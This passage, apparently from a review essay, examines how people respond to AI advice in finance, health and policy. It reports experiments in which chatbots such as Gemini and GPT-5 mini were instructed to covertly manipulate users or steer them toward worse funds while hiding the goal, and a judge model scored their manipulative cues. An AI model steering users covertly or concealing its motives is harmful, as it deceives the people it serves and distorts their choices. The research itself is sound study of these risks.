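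The flipped beliefs give more support to the idea that people are careful about health. The chatbot flipped the beliefs of 327 of 502 people (65%) in finance and 271 of 492 (55%) in health, although the cards had flipped more people's beliefs in health. The ten-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. It may be slightly understated, because in health the researchers also counted people who ended exactly at the midpoint, while in policy people had to cross it.

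Adding the two measures gives the share of all participants who made a large move towards the side they heard argued. After the manipulative chatbot, this was 56% in finance, 57% in health and about 53% in policy. After the cards, it was 25%, 52% and 40%. The chatbot moved nearly the same share of people in every domain, while the cards moved about twice the share in health as in finance. The sum is only a rough guide because it mixes two different thresholds, but it gives no sign of a general resistance to health claims.

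### Why the health cards worked so well

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, and suggest that the way they presented the cards may explain this. The finance cards gave analysts' views under the headings "bulls say" and "bears say". The policy cards summarised opinions supposedly found through a Google search. The health cards were reviews from a supposed focus group, with titles such as "A total lifesaver". Participants saw three favourable reviews of one supplement and three critical reviews of the other.

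Readers may well trust other users more than analysts, because users seem to have tried the product and to have nothing to sell. If so, the cards differed in how trustworthy their source seemed, as well as in their subject. The health result is also hard to reconcile with strong vigilance, because six anonymous reviews were enough to move half of the participants a long way. But much of the reviews' content repeated descriptions that participants had already read, so believing them was not especially rash.

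The scales may also have contributed. On the health scale, people rated how strongly they preferred one supplement, and could move from 60 to 80 without giving anything up. On the finance scale, they divided a sum of money between funds, and a sensible investor has a reason to keep some in each even after hearing good arguments for one of them. This would make strengthening rarer in finance whatever people believed. The difference in scales cannot explain why the chatbot overcame people's caution so much better than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation allowed people to explore the technical details of the funds, which six short cards did not.

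### What people did with their money

The chatbot had less effect on behaviour than on belief. With explicit steering, 62% of the finance group staked their extra bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. In the policy group, 15% donated, compared with 12%, and in the health group, 11% paid for a trial, compared with 10%. Only the finance difference was statistically significant.

The three offers were too different for these figures to show that people are six times as credulous about investments as about supplements. Someone who staked £1 could gain £1 or lose 50p, which is a good bet if the two outcomes are equally likely. Donors gave their money away, and buyers had to want the product. Participants could also stake money on whatever investment strategy they had settled on, so even those who ignored the chatbot's advice could take up the finance offer.

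Requests for a professional adviser are even harder to interpret. The study treats them as a commitment to the chosen fund or supplement, but a person who asks for an adviser may want to verify the choice with a second opinion before investing or taking the supplement. After talking to the manipulative chatbot, 20% of participants in the finance domain and 21% in the health domain asked for an adviser. The shares were slightly lower after the cards (17% and 20%), but the differences were not statistically significant.

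### A weaker chatbot in health

Akbulut and colleagues also consider whether Gemini performed worse in health. Its safety training may have made it stick more closely to the information in its instructions, making the conversation duller. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Without explicit steering, they rated its subject knowledge at 2.78 out of 5 in health, 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. They also found it less helpful in health than in finance (2.71 against 3.90) and more repetitive (4.25 against 3.90).

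Inventing the supplements may have made this worse. A chatbot that must not make up facts has little to add about a tablet that does not exist, but it can discuss diversification or the prospects of robotics at length without any facts about a particular fund. This might explain why the chatbot with only a covert goal strengthened fewer health beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%), which is the oddest result in the study.

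The ratings could also reflect vigilance. People who scrutinise health claims more closely might mark down a chatbot that would have impressed them on investments. Participants were less inclined to agree that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves in health (2.73) than in finance (3.80), which is close to a judgement of honesty. But a chatbot that keeps repeating the same arguments for one tablet gives people good reason to think it isn't trying to help them. Without independent ratings of the conversations, there is no way to tell whether people judged the chatbot more harshly on health or it performed worse there.

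The chatbot also influenced beliefs about health, where people rated its knowledge lower than in finance. With explicit steering, its knowledge rating was still only 3.32 in health, compared with 4.21 in finance, yet it strengthened more beliefs in health. Predictions based only on stated trust would have been wrong about which topic showed the larger effect.

The stakes were low in every domain. Nobody took a supplement or invested their savings, and participants risked a few pounds at most. If people become vigilant because a mistake could damage their health, as the heuristic-systematic model implies, participants had little reason to be vigilant here. Akbulut and colleagues accept that an online study without real harm does not closely resemble ordinary life, and King warns that the observed behaviour does not necessarily predict what people do outside the laboratory.

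### Manipulation attempted and manipulation achieved

The researchers also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people, which they call its propensity, separately from its efficacy in changing beliefs and behaviour. A second language model checked the replies from the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with only a covert goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to malign another group.

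On public policy, explicit steering led the chatbot to give more than three times as many manipulative replies but made almost no difference to the outcome. It strengthened 56% of beliefs and flipped 49%, compared with 55% and 46% without explicit steering. Similar shares of the two groups signed the petition (40% and 39%), and 15% of each donated. Across the three domains, Akbulut and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering on 12 outcomes and found a significant difference on three.

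Two of those three were in health, where explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. So the instruction to manipulate seems to have helped most in the domain where DeepMind found the chatbot least effective. The manipulative chatbot may have done better by making things up about the supplements, rather than because of the cues themselves. Its suggested tactics included false promises, while the chatbot with only a covert goal was told not to invent misinformation. The researchers did not count cues in the health conversations because they had validated the judging model only on policy.

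Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's side in conversations that contained them, and more likely to move when the chatbot maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. People may have recognised the appeals to fear or guilt as attempts to persuade them and discounted them, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. But the chatbot may equally have used these appeals when a participant was already resisting. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran.

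The cue rates are uncertain. The judging model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that academic experts had labelled. Its accuracy was 57.3%, measured against ordinary human raters, on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts agreed with the judge somewhat more than with those raters, but still only weakly (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The exact figure of 30.3% is therefore less certain than the finding that instructions to manipulate made cues more frequent.

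A few months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had found a similar gap between attempts at manipulation and their effects, using a British study of 610 people and a set of simulated conversations. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many people the two models influenced.

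Other evaluations measure only whether a model will try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, while OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. These results help in judging how far to trust a developer's safeguards, but not in judging how vigilant readers are, because the study did not measure how many readers would believe the arguments.

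### Differences between countries

Results differed by participants' country on nearly every measure. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the US on four outcomes in each of three domains, and 22 of the 24 comparisons were significant. The UK and the US differed significantly in only five of the 12 comparisons in the appendix.

In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the other participants to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, donate, consult an adviser or pay for a trial. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions. These comparisons combine the chatbot and card groups, so they do not isolate responses to AI. The materials also differed, since Indian participants read about Indian policies and funds.

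The mix of countries cannot explain the contrast between finance and health, because Indians made up 27% of the finance sample and 26% of the health sample. But the odds ratio of 4.76 combines three countries and may not be right for any one of them, and a ranking of domains found in Britain might not hold in India.

### How to isolate vigilance

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, used a neutral chatbot as its baseline, which allows a better comparison than cards do. The 233 participants made financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. One chatbot was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same goal and a set of influence tactics. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option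 and three inferior ones, so moving towards the promoted option was a mistake. In DeepMind's experiment, moving towards the chatbot's choice might not have been a mistake, because neither fund was better for every investor and the policies were partly a matter of values.

The journal PNAS published a version of this experiment in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the misleading chatbots shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those chatbots helpful. This is better evidence than DeepMind's that people are easier to mislead about money than about some other subjects, though the sample was small and the decisions were imaginary. The domains were also loosely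 defined, since one of the "financial" decisions was about choosing a weight-loss medication. The worse options may also have been more tempting in one domain than in the other.

To isolate vigilance, an experimenter would also have to control what people hear. A live chatbot argues better on some subjects than on others, so fixed answers of the same length and confidence would be better. Half of the claims in each domain should be true and half false. A separate group of people who know little about either subject could rate the claims beforehand, so that the false claims about supplements are no more obviously false than those about funds. Each participant would then judge claims from both domains on the same scale, with similar amounts of money at stake. Letting participants search for evidence, and recording when they did, would measure verification as well.

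The mix of true and false claims would show whether participants were more discerning about supplements than about funds, or only more sceptical. DeepMind's study could not have shown this even with perfectly matched cards, because it did not include a set of claims that the researchers knew to be true or false.

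## Medical answers and the difficulty of spotting a wrong one

People tend to trust medical advice less when they believe an AI wrote it. This caution would be most useful if they could tell wrong answers from right ones and doubted the wrong ones more. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade AI answers and then showed the answers to lay readers, who trusted the poor ones nearly as much as the good ones. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

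### Good and poor answers from GPT-3

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply to patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them as well. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the quality of its answers is now only of historical interest. Four practising physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate by saying "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe", and 56% met this standard. The other 44% counted as low accuracy, which could include answers that most of the physicians were merely unsure about.

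The main experiment used 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors. Each of the 96 participants read ten of them without knowing who wrote them, and imagined being the patient. They said whether each answer was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on the other measures.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
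| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers only slightly above the low-accuracy ones. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, participants' d′ was about 0.5 and their c about −1.4, which is a strong lean towards accepting the answers. Hubeny and colleagues found the same d′ for political headlines, but their participants leaned towards rejecting them. The comparison is rough, because low-accuracy answers are not always false. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

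The finding that people rated AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers is less telling. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and may not have given their most thorough answers. Some of their replies were also badly written, including one about taping an athlete's fingers that contained several typing errors. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand (3.97, compared with 4.58 and 4.48 for the two kinds of AI answer), so they may simply have preferred clearer writing. But clarity cannot explain why they distinguished so little between good and poor AI answers, since they found both about equally easy to understand.

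The physicians may have graded the AI answers too harshly. Three of the four graders also rated the doctors' answers, knowing who had written each one, and judged the AI answers less accurate. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing who had written them and found no significant difference. If the original graders marked some answers down because an AI had written them, lay readers may have been right to accept those answers.

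Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models, because those models also produce made-up information. That suggests bad answers will persist, but it doesn't show that readers will find them equally hard to spot. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who has lived with a condition for years might notice more errors in answers about it.

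### Strange errors and ordinary ones

Readers seem to be much better at spotting strange errors. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish university students one of three conversations in which an AI assistant recommended exercise for mental health. The first was accurate. The second claimed that exercise "detoxifies the brain" and can completely replace psychotherapy for clinical depression. The third claimed that contracting muscles generates electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same style and at the same length.

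On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the accurate conversation 5.30 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.36. The accurate conversation scored about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the moderately pseudoscientific one. The gap in trust between good and poor answers in the GPT-3 experiment was only about 0.2.

Knowledge of the subject could explain much of this difference. Most students know something about exercise, and a reader can find "stress toxins" in the muscles odd without knowing any neuroscience. Few people know which conditions lung surgery can treat. But the study was small, with 33 students and a single conversation in each group, so one silly phrase could have lowered the ratings of a whole conversation. The most dangerous claim was probably that exercise can replace psychotherapy. Because it appeared alongside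 the claim about detoxifying the brain, the ratings do not show whether the students would have caught it on its own.

The students did not reject even the muscle fields outright, as the score of 3.36 is only slightly below the middle of the scale. Their willingness to share the conversation with someone seeking similar advice did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Students who were more aware of the limits of their own health knowledge gave the two pseudoscientific conversations lower ratings (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but rated the accurate one about the same as other students did (−0.04). They seem to have been better at telling accurate conversations from false ones, rather than more sceptical of all of them. Rządeczka and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

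Strangeness is an unreliable sign of error, however, because good medical advice can also sound wrong. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults conversations between a person seeking health advice and one of three advisers: a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, and others read advice that was accurate but counterintuitive. For example, a person who wanted to lower their cholesterol was told either that they should eat less saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was acceptable if they ate fewer carbohydrates. A person with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care or, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely, to manage it as acid reflux.

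Participants rated the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. They rated intuitive advice at 3.46 and counterintuitive advice at 3.12, so the source and the content mattered about equally for credibility. When participants rated whether the patient should take the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4, whether it was intuitive changed the rating by 0.28 points, about twice as much as whether the adviser was human. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source, which is true for whether the patient should take the advice but not clearly for credibility. The result also depends on how surprising they made the counterintuitive advice.

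Counterintuitive advice was rated 0.48 points less credible than intuitive advice in the higher-stakes chest-pain scenario, but only 0.20 points less in the cholesterol one. Intuitive advice was about equally credible in both (roughly 3.5 for chest pain and 3.4 for cholesterol), while counterintuitive advice averaged 3.0 for chest pain and 3.2 for cholesterol. So participants seem to have been more sceptical of surprising advice, rather than of all advice, when the danger was greater. That is sensible, because staying at home with a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, but here the advice they doubted was correct. There was only one scenario at each level of risk, so the difference could also come from the medical topics themselves.

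### When the question leads to a bad answer

Participants in these experiments judged finished answers to other people's questions. When patients consult a chatbot themselves, the answer depends partly on what they tell it. To study this, Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots, in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that participants correctly identified the condition only about a third of the time, and that only 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room or stay at home.

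These figures measure the users' conclusions, not the models' knowledge. Riddle notes that language models have matched or outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning in some controlled tests. Bean attributes the gap to people not knowing what to tell the model, whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. Two participants in his trial described the same life-threatening scenario slightly differently. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other did not use that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home.

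The second participant would have had trouble spotting the mistake, because aspirin is a common recommendation for a headache. A general distrust of chatbots might have led them to call a doctor, but it would not have helped them identify the detail they had left out. Users can also reach the wrong conclusion by misreading or ignoring a good answer, and the two overall figures do not separate these cases from those where the answer itself was wrong.

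Patients' questions can also contain mistakes. *MedRedFlag* (2026) is a collection of more than 1,100 real health questions from Reddit that each contain a wrong assumption a good answer would have to correct. The patient from the first example might ask how soon after starting the capsule she can stop taking her tablets. If a chatbot replied "after two weeks", the answer would fit what she already believed, so content vigilance would not lead her to doubt it. She would be more likely to doubt the correct reply, which is that the capsule does not work.

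Chatbots also make mistakes when the user's wording is not to blame. Riddle describes a second study, co-written by Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, in which researchers gave medical scenarios directly to chatbots. The chatbots treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were. One failed to send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to the emergency department. Nadkarni said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but misjudged how long patients could wait in more complicated cases. OpenAI replied that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, and that Bean's trial had used an older version whose problems it has partly corrected.

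An answer can therefore name the right condition but understate its urgency. This mistake may be especially hard to catch, because a patient who looks up the diagnosis will find that it matches her symptoms and may then trust the rest of the answer.

### The same advice under an AI label

Researchers can measure source vigilance separately by keeping the advice the same and changing only its supposed author. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) did this in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, using four medical conversations about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the answers, and a physician edited and checked them. Participants read that the author was a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, and the second had 1,230, representative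 of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity.

In the first experiment, participants rated the AI-labelled advice as less reliable (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less empathetic (by 0.27) than the physician-labelled advice, but equally easy to understand. The second experiment repeated these findings and showed that people were also less willing to follow AI-labelled advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Labelling the AI advice as supervised by a physician did not help. But when participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group did so. Saving a link takes much less trust than following medical advice, so this shows only that distrust did not stop people from being curious.

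Every answer in those experiments was medically sound, so the results cannot show whether an AI label makes people more discerning or only more sceptical.

Later studies have found the same preference for human authors. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, the human nurse had an advantage even though all three advisers gave the same advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even when the physician used it only for administration. Label effects may be weaker in everyday life, because Landrum and colleagues removed participants who could not correctly identify the adviser, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment. Their results therefore describe people who had noticed the label.

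Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, showed 142 people health information written by either professionals or a language model, and labelled it as human or AI regardless of who had written it. Participants trusted the language model's text more than the professionals' text, but they also trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. These results suggest that an AI's text would be most persuasive under a professional's name. The kind of question (general, about symptoms or about treatment) made no significant difference. A laboratory study with 40 people supported the main findings.

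Shekar and colleagues also tested labels on 100 people, and the labels generally had little effect. However, participants found high-accuracy AI answers more trustworthy when the answers were labelled as written by a doctor. The same label did not significantly increase trust in low-accuracy answers. Readers might have noticed something wrong with the poor answers, but the researchers divided a small sample between three labels and made many comparisons, so the result needs repeating.

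Some studies ask people to guess who the author was instead of telling them with a label. In the exercise study, 62% of the students correctly guessed that an AI was involved, but they found the conversations no less credible than the other students did. Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that labels should not be the main protection against misinformation, but their study is weak evidence for this because they never told anyone who the author was and asked for guesses only after the ratings. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at guessing whether an AI or an expert had written psychological advice, but they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. They may have preferred experts, or assumed that the advice they liked came from one.

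Distrust of doctors does not necessarily extend to AI. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly tended to rate an AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and a human nurse as slightly less benevolent (−0.13). Patients who distrust medicine might therefore be less cautious with a medical chatbot than other patients are.

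### How distrust and poor discernment can coexist

One HealthTap patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no. The usual cause is a collapsed lung, and the treatment is to drain the air through a tube between the ribs. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed".

Suppose a reader sees GPT-3's answer with an AI label. She knows that chatbots make mistakes, so she trusts it less than she would have trusted the same words from a doctor. The label makes her more sceptical, but it doesn't help her recognise that this answer is wrong, because it would give her the same reason to doubt a correct answer about acid reflux. The content doesn't help her either, because surgeons do use lung reduction to treat emphysema, a different condition, so the answer may fit the little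 she knows. She might even take "not guaranteed" as a sign of care.

The signal detection formulas show how people can modestly distrust AI and still often accept its poor answers. Participants in the GPT-3 experiment accepted 95% of high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of low-accuracy ones. Suppose an AI label raised their threshold by 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effects Reis and colleagues found, and left d′ unchanged. They would then accept 91% of the good answers and 80% of the poor ones. To reject 80% of the poor answers by scepticism alone, they would have to raise the threshold by almost 2 standard deviations, and they would then also reject about 63% of the good ones. This calculation combines two different studies and is only an illustration.

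Distrust could still protect the reader if it led her to check the answer with a doctor, who could tell her that the surgery was the wrong treatment even though she could not have worked that out herself. In the GPT-3 experiment, however, participants' intention to look for more information did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. To catch the poor answers, they would have had to check the good ones too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) suggests that the more relevant decision is whether to ask a chatbot at all, because users may lack the medical knowledge to verify its answer reliably.

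Wrong answers can mislead physicians too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers to medical cases with and without help from a language model. Physicians adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time when their own had been wrong, and resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time when their own had been right.

Physicians adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when it had a citation and in 34% when it did not. They accepted incorrect advice in 65% of cases with a citation and in 8% without one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, but the physicians appear to have lowered their threshold for accepting advice when it had a citation, even if the advice was wrong.

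## Investment advice from a chatbot with a conflict of interest

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a chatbot that covertly promoted one of two funds. Investors who knew that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice followed its advice about as often as everyone else. The persuasion knowledge model implies that suspicion of motives should have protected them from bad advice, since most people know that someone who recommends an investment may earn a commission on it.

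### Two funds with one right answer

The experiment ran online in April and May 2026, with 2,300 people acting as investors. Each received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25p, in each of six periods. They decided once, at the start, how much to put into an index fund each period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

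Investors then chose between two providers whose funds tracked this same index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. If x is the payment, β the fixed fee, α the percentage fee and G the growth of the index, the investor ends up with

R = (x − β)(1 − α)G

G is the same for both providers, so only the fees matter. For someone who pays in 100 units each time, (x − β)(1 − α) is 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 with B, so B is better whether the market rises or falls. For someone who pays in 45 units, A is better (39.13 against 37.83), because B's fixed fee of 6 units is a large share of a small payment. The providers are equal at 66.7 units. One provider was therefore better for each investor, whatever their attitude to risk, which was not true of the funds in DeepMind's study. Without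 advice, 64% chose the better provider.

The wrong choice cost very little. The index grows by 18% per period on average, so six equal payments grow to about 11.1 times a single payment. Someone who paid in 100 units and chose A lost about 22 units on average, or 6p. The largest expected loss, for someone who paid in the minimum of 15 units, was about 9p. Participants earned roughly 32p a minute, so spending a minute on the arithmetic would have cost them more than it saved, though they could not have known that beforehand. But the 6p was 2.2% of the fund's final value, and the same percentage of £50,000 in real savings would be about £1,100.

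### How far the advice moved people

Investors in every group except the one without advice had to send an adviser between one and ten messages. For some, the adviser was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers presented either neutrally as an AI adviser or as the bank's own AI adviser. In both cases, the researchers picked one provider at random for each investor and told the chatbot to steer the investor subtly towards it. When they asked the model to identify the better provider, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from its instructions rather than from an inability to compare the providers.

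Other investors talked to a human, either an ordinary participant or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. These advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider the researchers assigned them to promote.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 64% | 0.70 | 0 |
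| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% | 0.73 | −0.77 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% | 0.90 | −0.83 |
| Human, ordinary participant | 80% | 49% | 0.82 | −0.44 |
| Human, financial adviser | 82% | 38% | 0.63 | −0.61 |

The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to these percentages, counting a choice of the promoted fund as accepting the advice. With the neutral chatbot, for example, 87% accepted good advice and 66% accepted bad advice. Nobody promoted a fund to the group without advice, so its c is 0 by definition. Discernment was roughly the same in every row, but the threshold for accepting advice was much lower with a chatbot. Investors followed less of both the good and the bad advice when it came from ordinary participants rather than a chatbot, so they were more sceptical of these advisers but not clearly better at judging their advice.

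Financial knowledge did not protect people much either. Investors who paid in at least 67 units, for whom B was better, had higher financial literacy on average, and 88% of them chose correctly without advice. When either chatbot promoted A, only 48% did. Among those who paid in less, for whom A was better, just 28% chose correctly without advice, which is worse than guessing. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may simply have looked for the lower management fee. That rule favours B for everyone, so the first group may have been right partly by luck. The second group had more to gain from good advice. When the chatbot promoted A to them, 74% chose correctly with the neutral version and 86% with the bank's.

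### Whether investors noticed the steering

In the bank condition, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not its size or which fund would earn it. A vigilant listener in Oktar and colleagues' model would still have ignored the recommendation and judged only the arguments about fees.

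We cannot tell whether investors considered the bank's motive and dismissed it or never thought about it. The comprehension questions about the instructions covered the number of decisions and the amount of money, not the bonus. Greubel and colleagues also did not ask whether people had noticed any steering. Satisfaction averaged 4.08 out of 5 when the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The lower score may mean that some investors sensed something was wrong, but on average they were still fairly satisfied with bad advice.

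*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) directly measured whether shoppers notice a chatbot steering them. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. When a search engine ranked sponsored books higher, 22% of readers chose one, compared with 61% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. Only 22% of the chatbot's users reported any bias. Those users were usually right about which books it had favoured, so the main difficulty was noticing the steering at all.

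Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group 56% still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from 61% was not statistically significant. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so choosing one was not necessarily a mistake. When readers later learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a $1 payment fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. People may object less to a hidden motive when they like the recommendation.

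In a study by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot told to hide its motive was less persuasive, but its bias was harder to detect. Under this instruction, 41% of readers chose a sponsored book and only 15% reported bias.

### When disclosing a conflict helps

Research on human advisers had already given reasons to doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people being advised. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and earned less than people who were not told about the conflict. One explanation is that disclosure made advisers feel free to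 exaggerate.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing could look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from a third party or when people could decide in private.

Later experiments were less discouraging. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) did not reproduce the harm. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that disclosure could improve advice when advisers could avoid the conflict, since many then preferred to have nothing to disclose. A bank that sells its own funds may be unable or unwilling to avoid the conflict.

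Social pressure is an unlikely explanation for the Bayreuth result, because an investor has little reason to worry about insulting a chatbot. The disclosure may have been too vague. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a much more specific disclosure reduced a chatbot's influence. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label that identified the chatbot as AI. Nearly everyone realised that it was an AI even without the label. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal, and their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

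That disclosure told people which way the chatbot was pushing, which the Bayreuth investors did not know. The order to hide the goal was also evidence of dishonesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure as a whole, so they cannot tell which part had the effect. The "Sponsored" labels also revealed which options the chatbot favoured but had little effect, so knowing which way a chatbot is pushing may not be enough on its own.

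It is also unclear whether the disclosure made people more discerning. Participants may have discounted sound arguments along with weak ones, and the policy questions had no objectively right answer against which to check their judgments. The Bayreuth task could settle this if investors read the chatbot's actual instructions, because one of its two funds is always better.

### Asking a chatbot to avoid embarrassment

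People may also go to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 participants imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt, caused either by unavoidable medical bills or by frivolous spending. Most preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing. Participants in these studies generally considered human advisers more competent, so some seem to have accepted advice they expected to be worse to avoid being judged.

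A second experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the advisers were said to be. An embarrassing enough problem or a competent enough AI could lead people to choose the AI. In a third experiment, participants described an embarrassing problem of their own and earned more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour to a human 33% of the time and to an AI 15% of the time.

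How often people use AI for financial advice is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it. Someone who hides her spending from a human adviser may still doubt the chatbot's answer, but checking it with a professional would mean admitting what she wanted to hide. Under the earlier rule for deciding what to check, embarrassment counts against checking. But an adviser who knows the real cause of a debt can give better advice about it.

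A chatbot that avoids upsetting people may also fail to correct their mistakes. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes another study by So, with Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross, in which a chatbot designed to challenge financial misconceptions produced a significant and lasting change in users' beliefs. An ordinary chatbot did about as well as a text box prompting people to reflect on why they held the belief. According to So, this is partly because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

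### Motive, competence and manner

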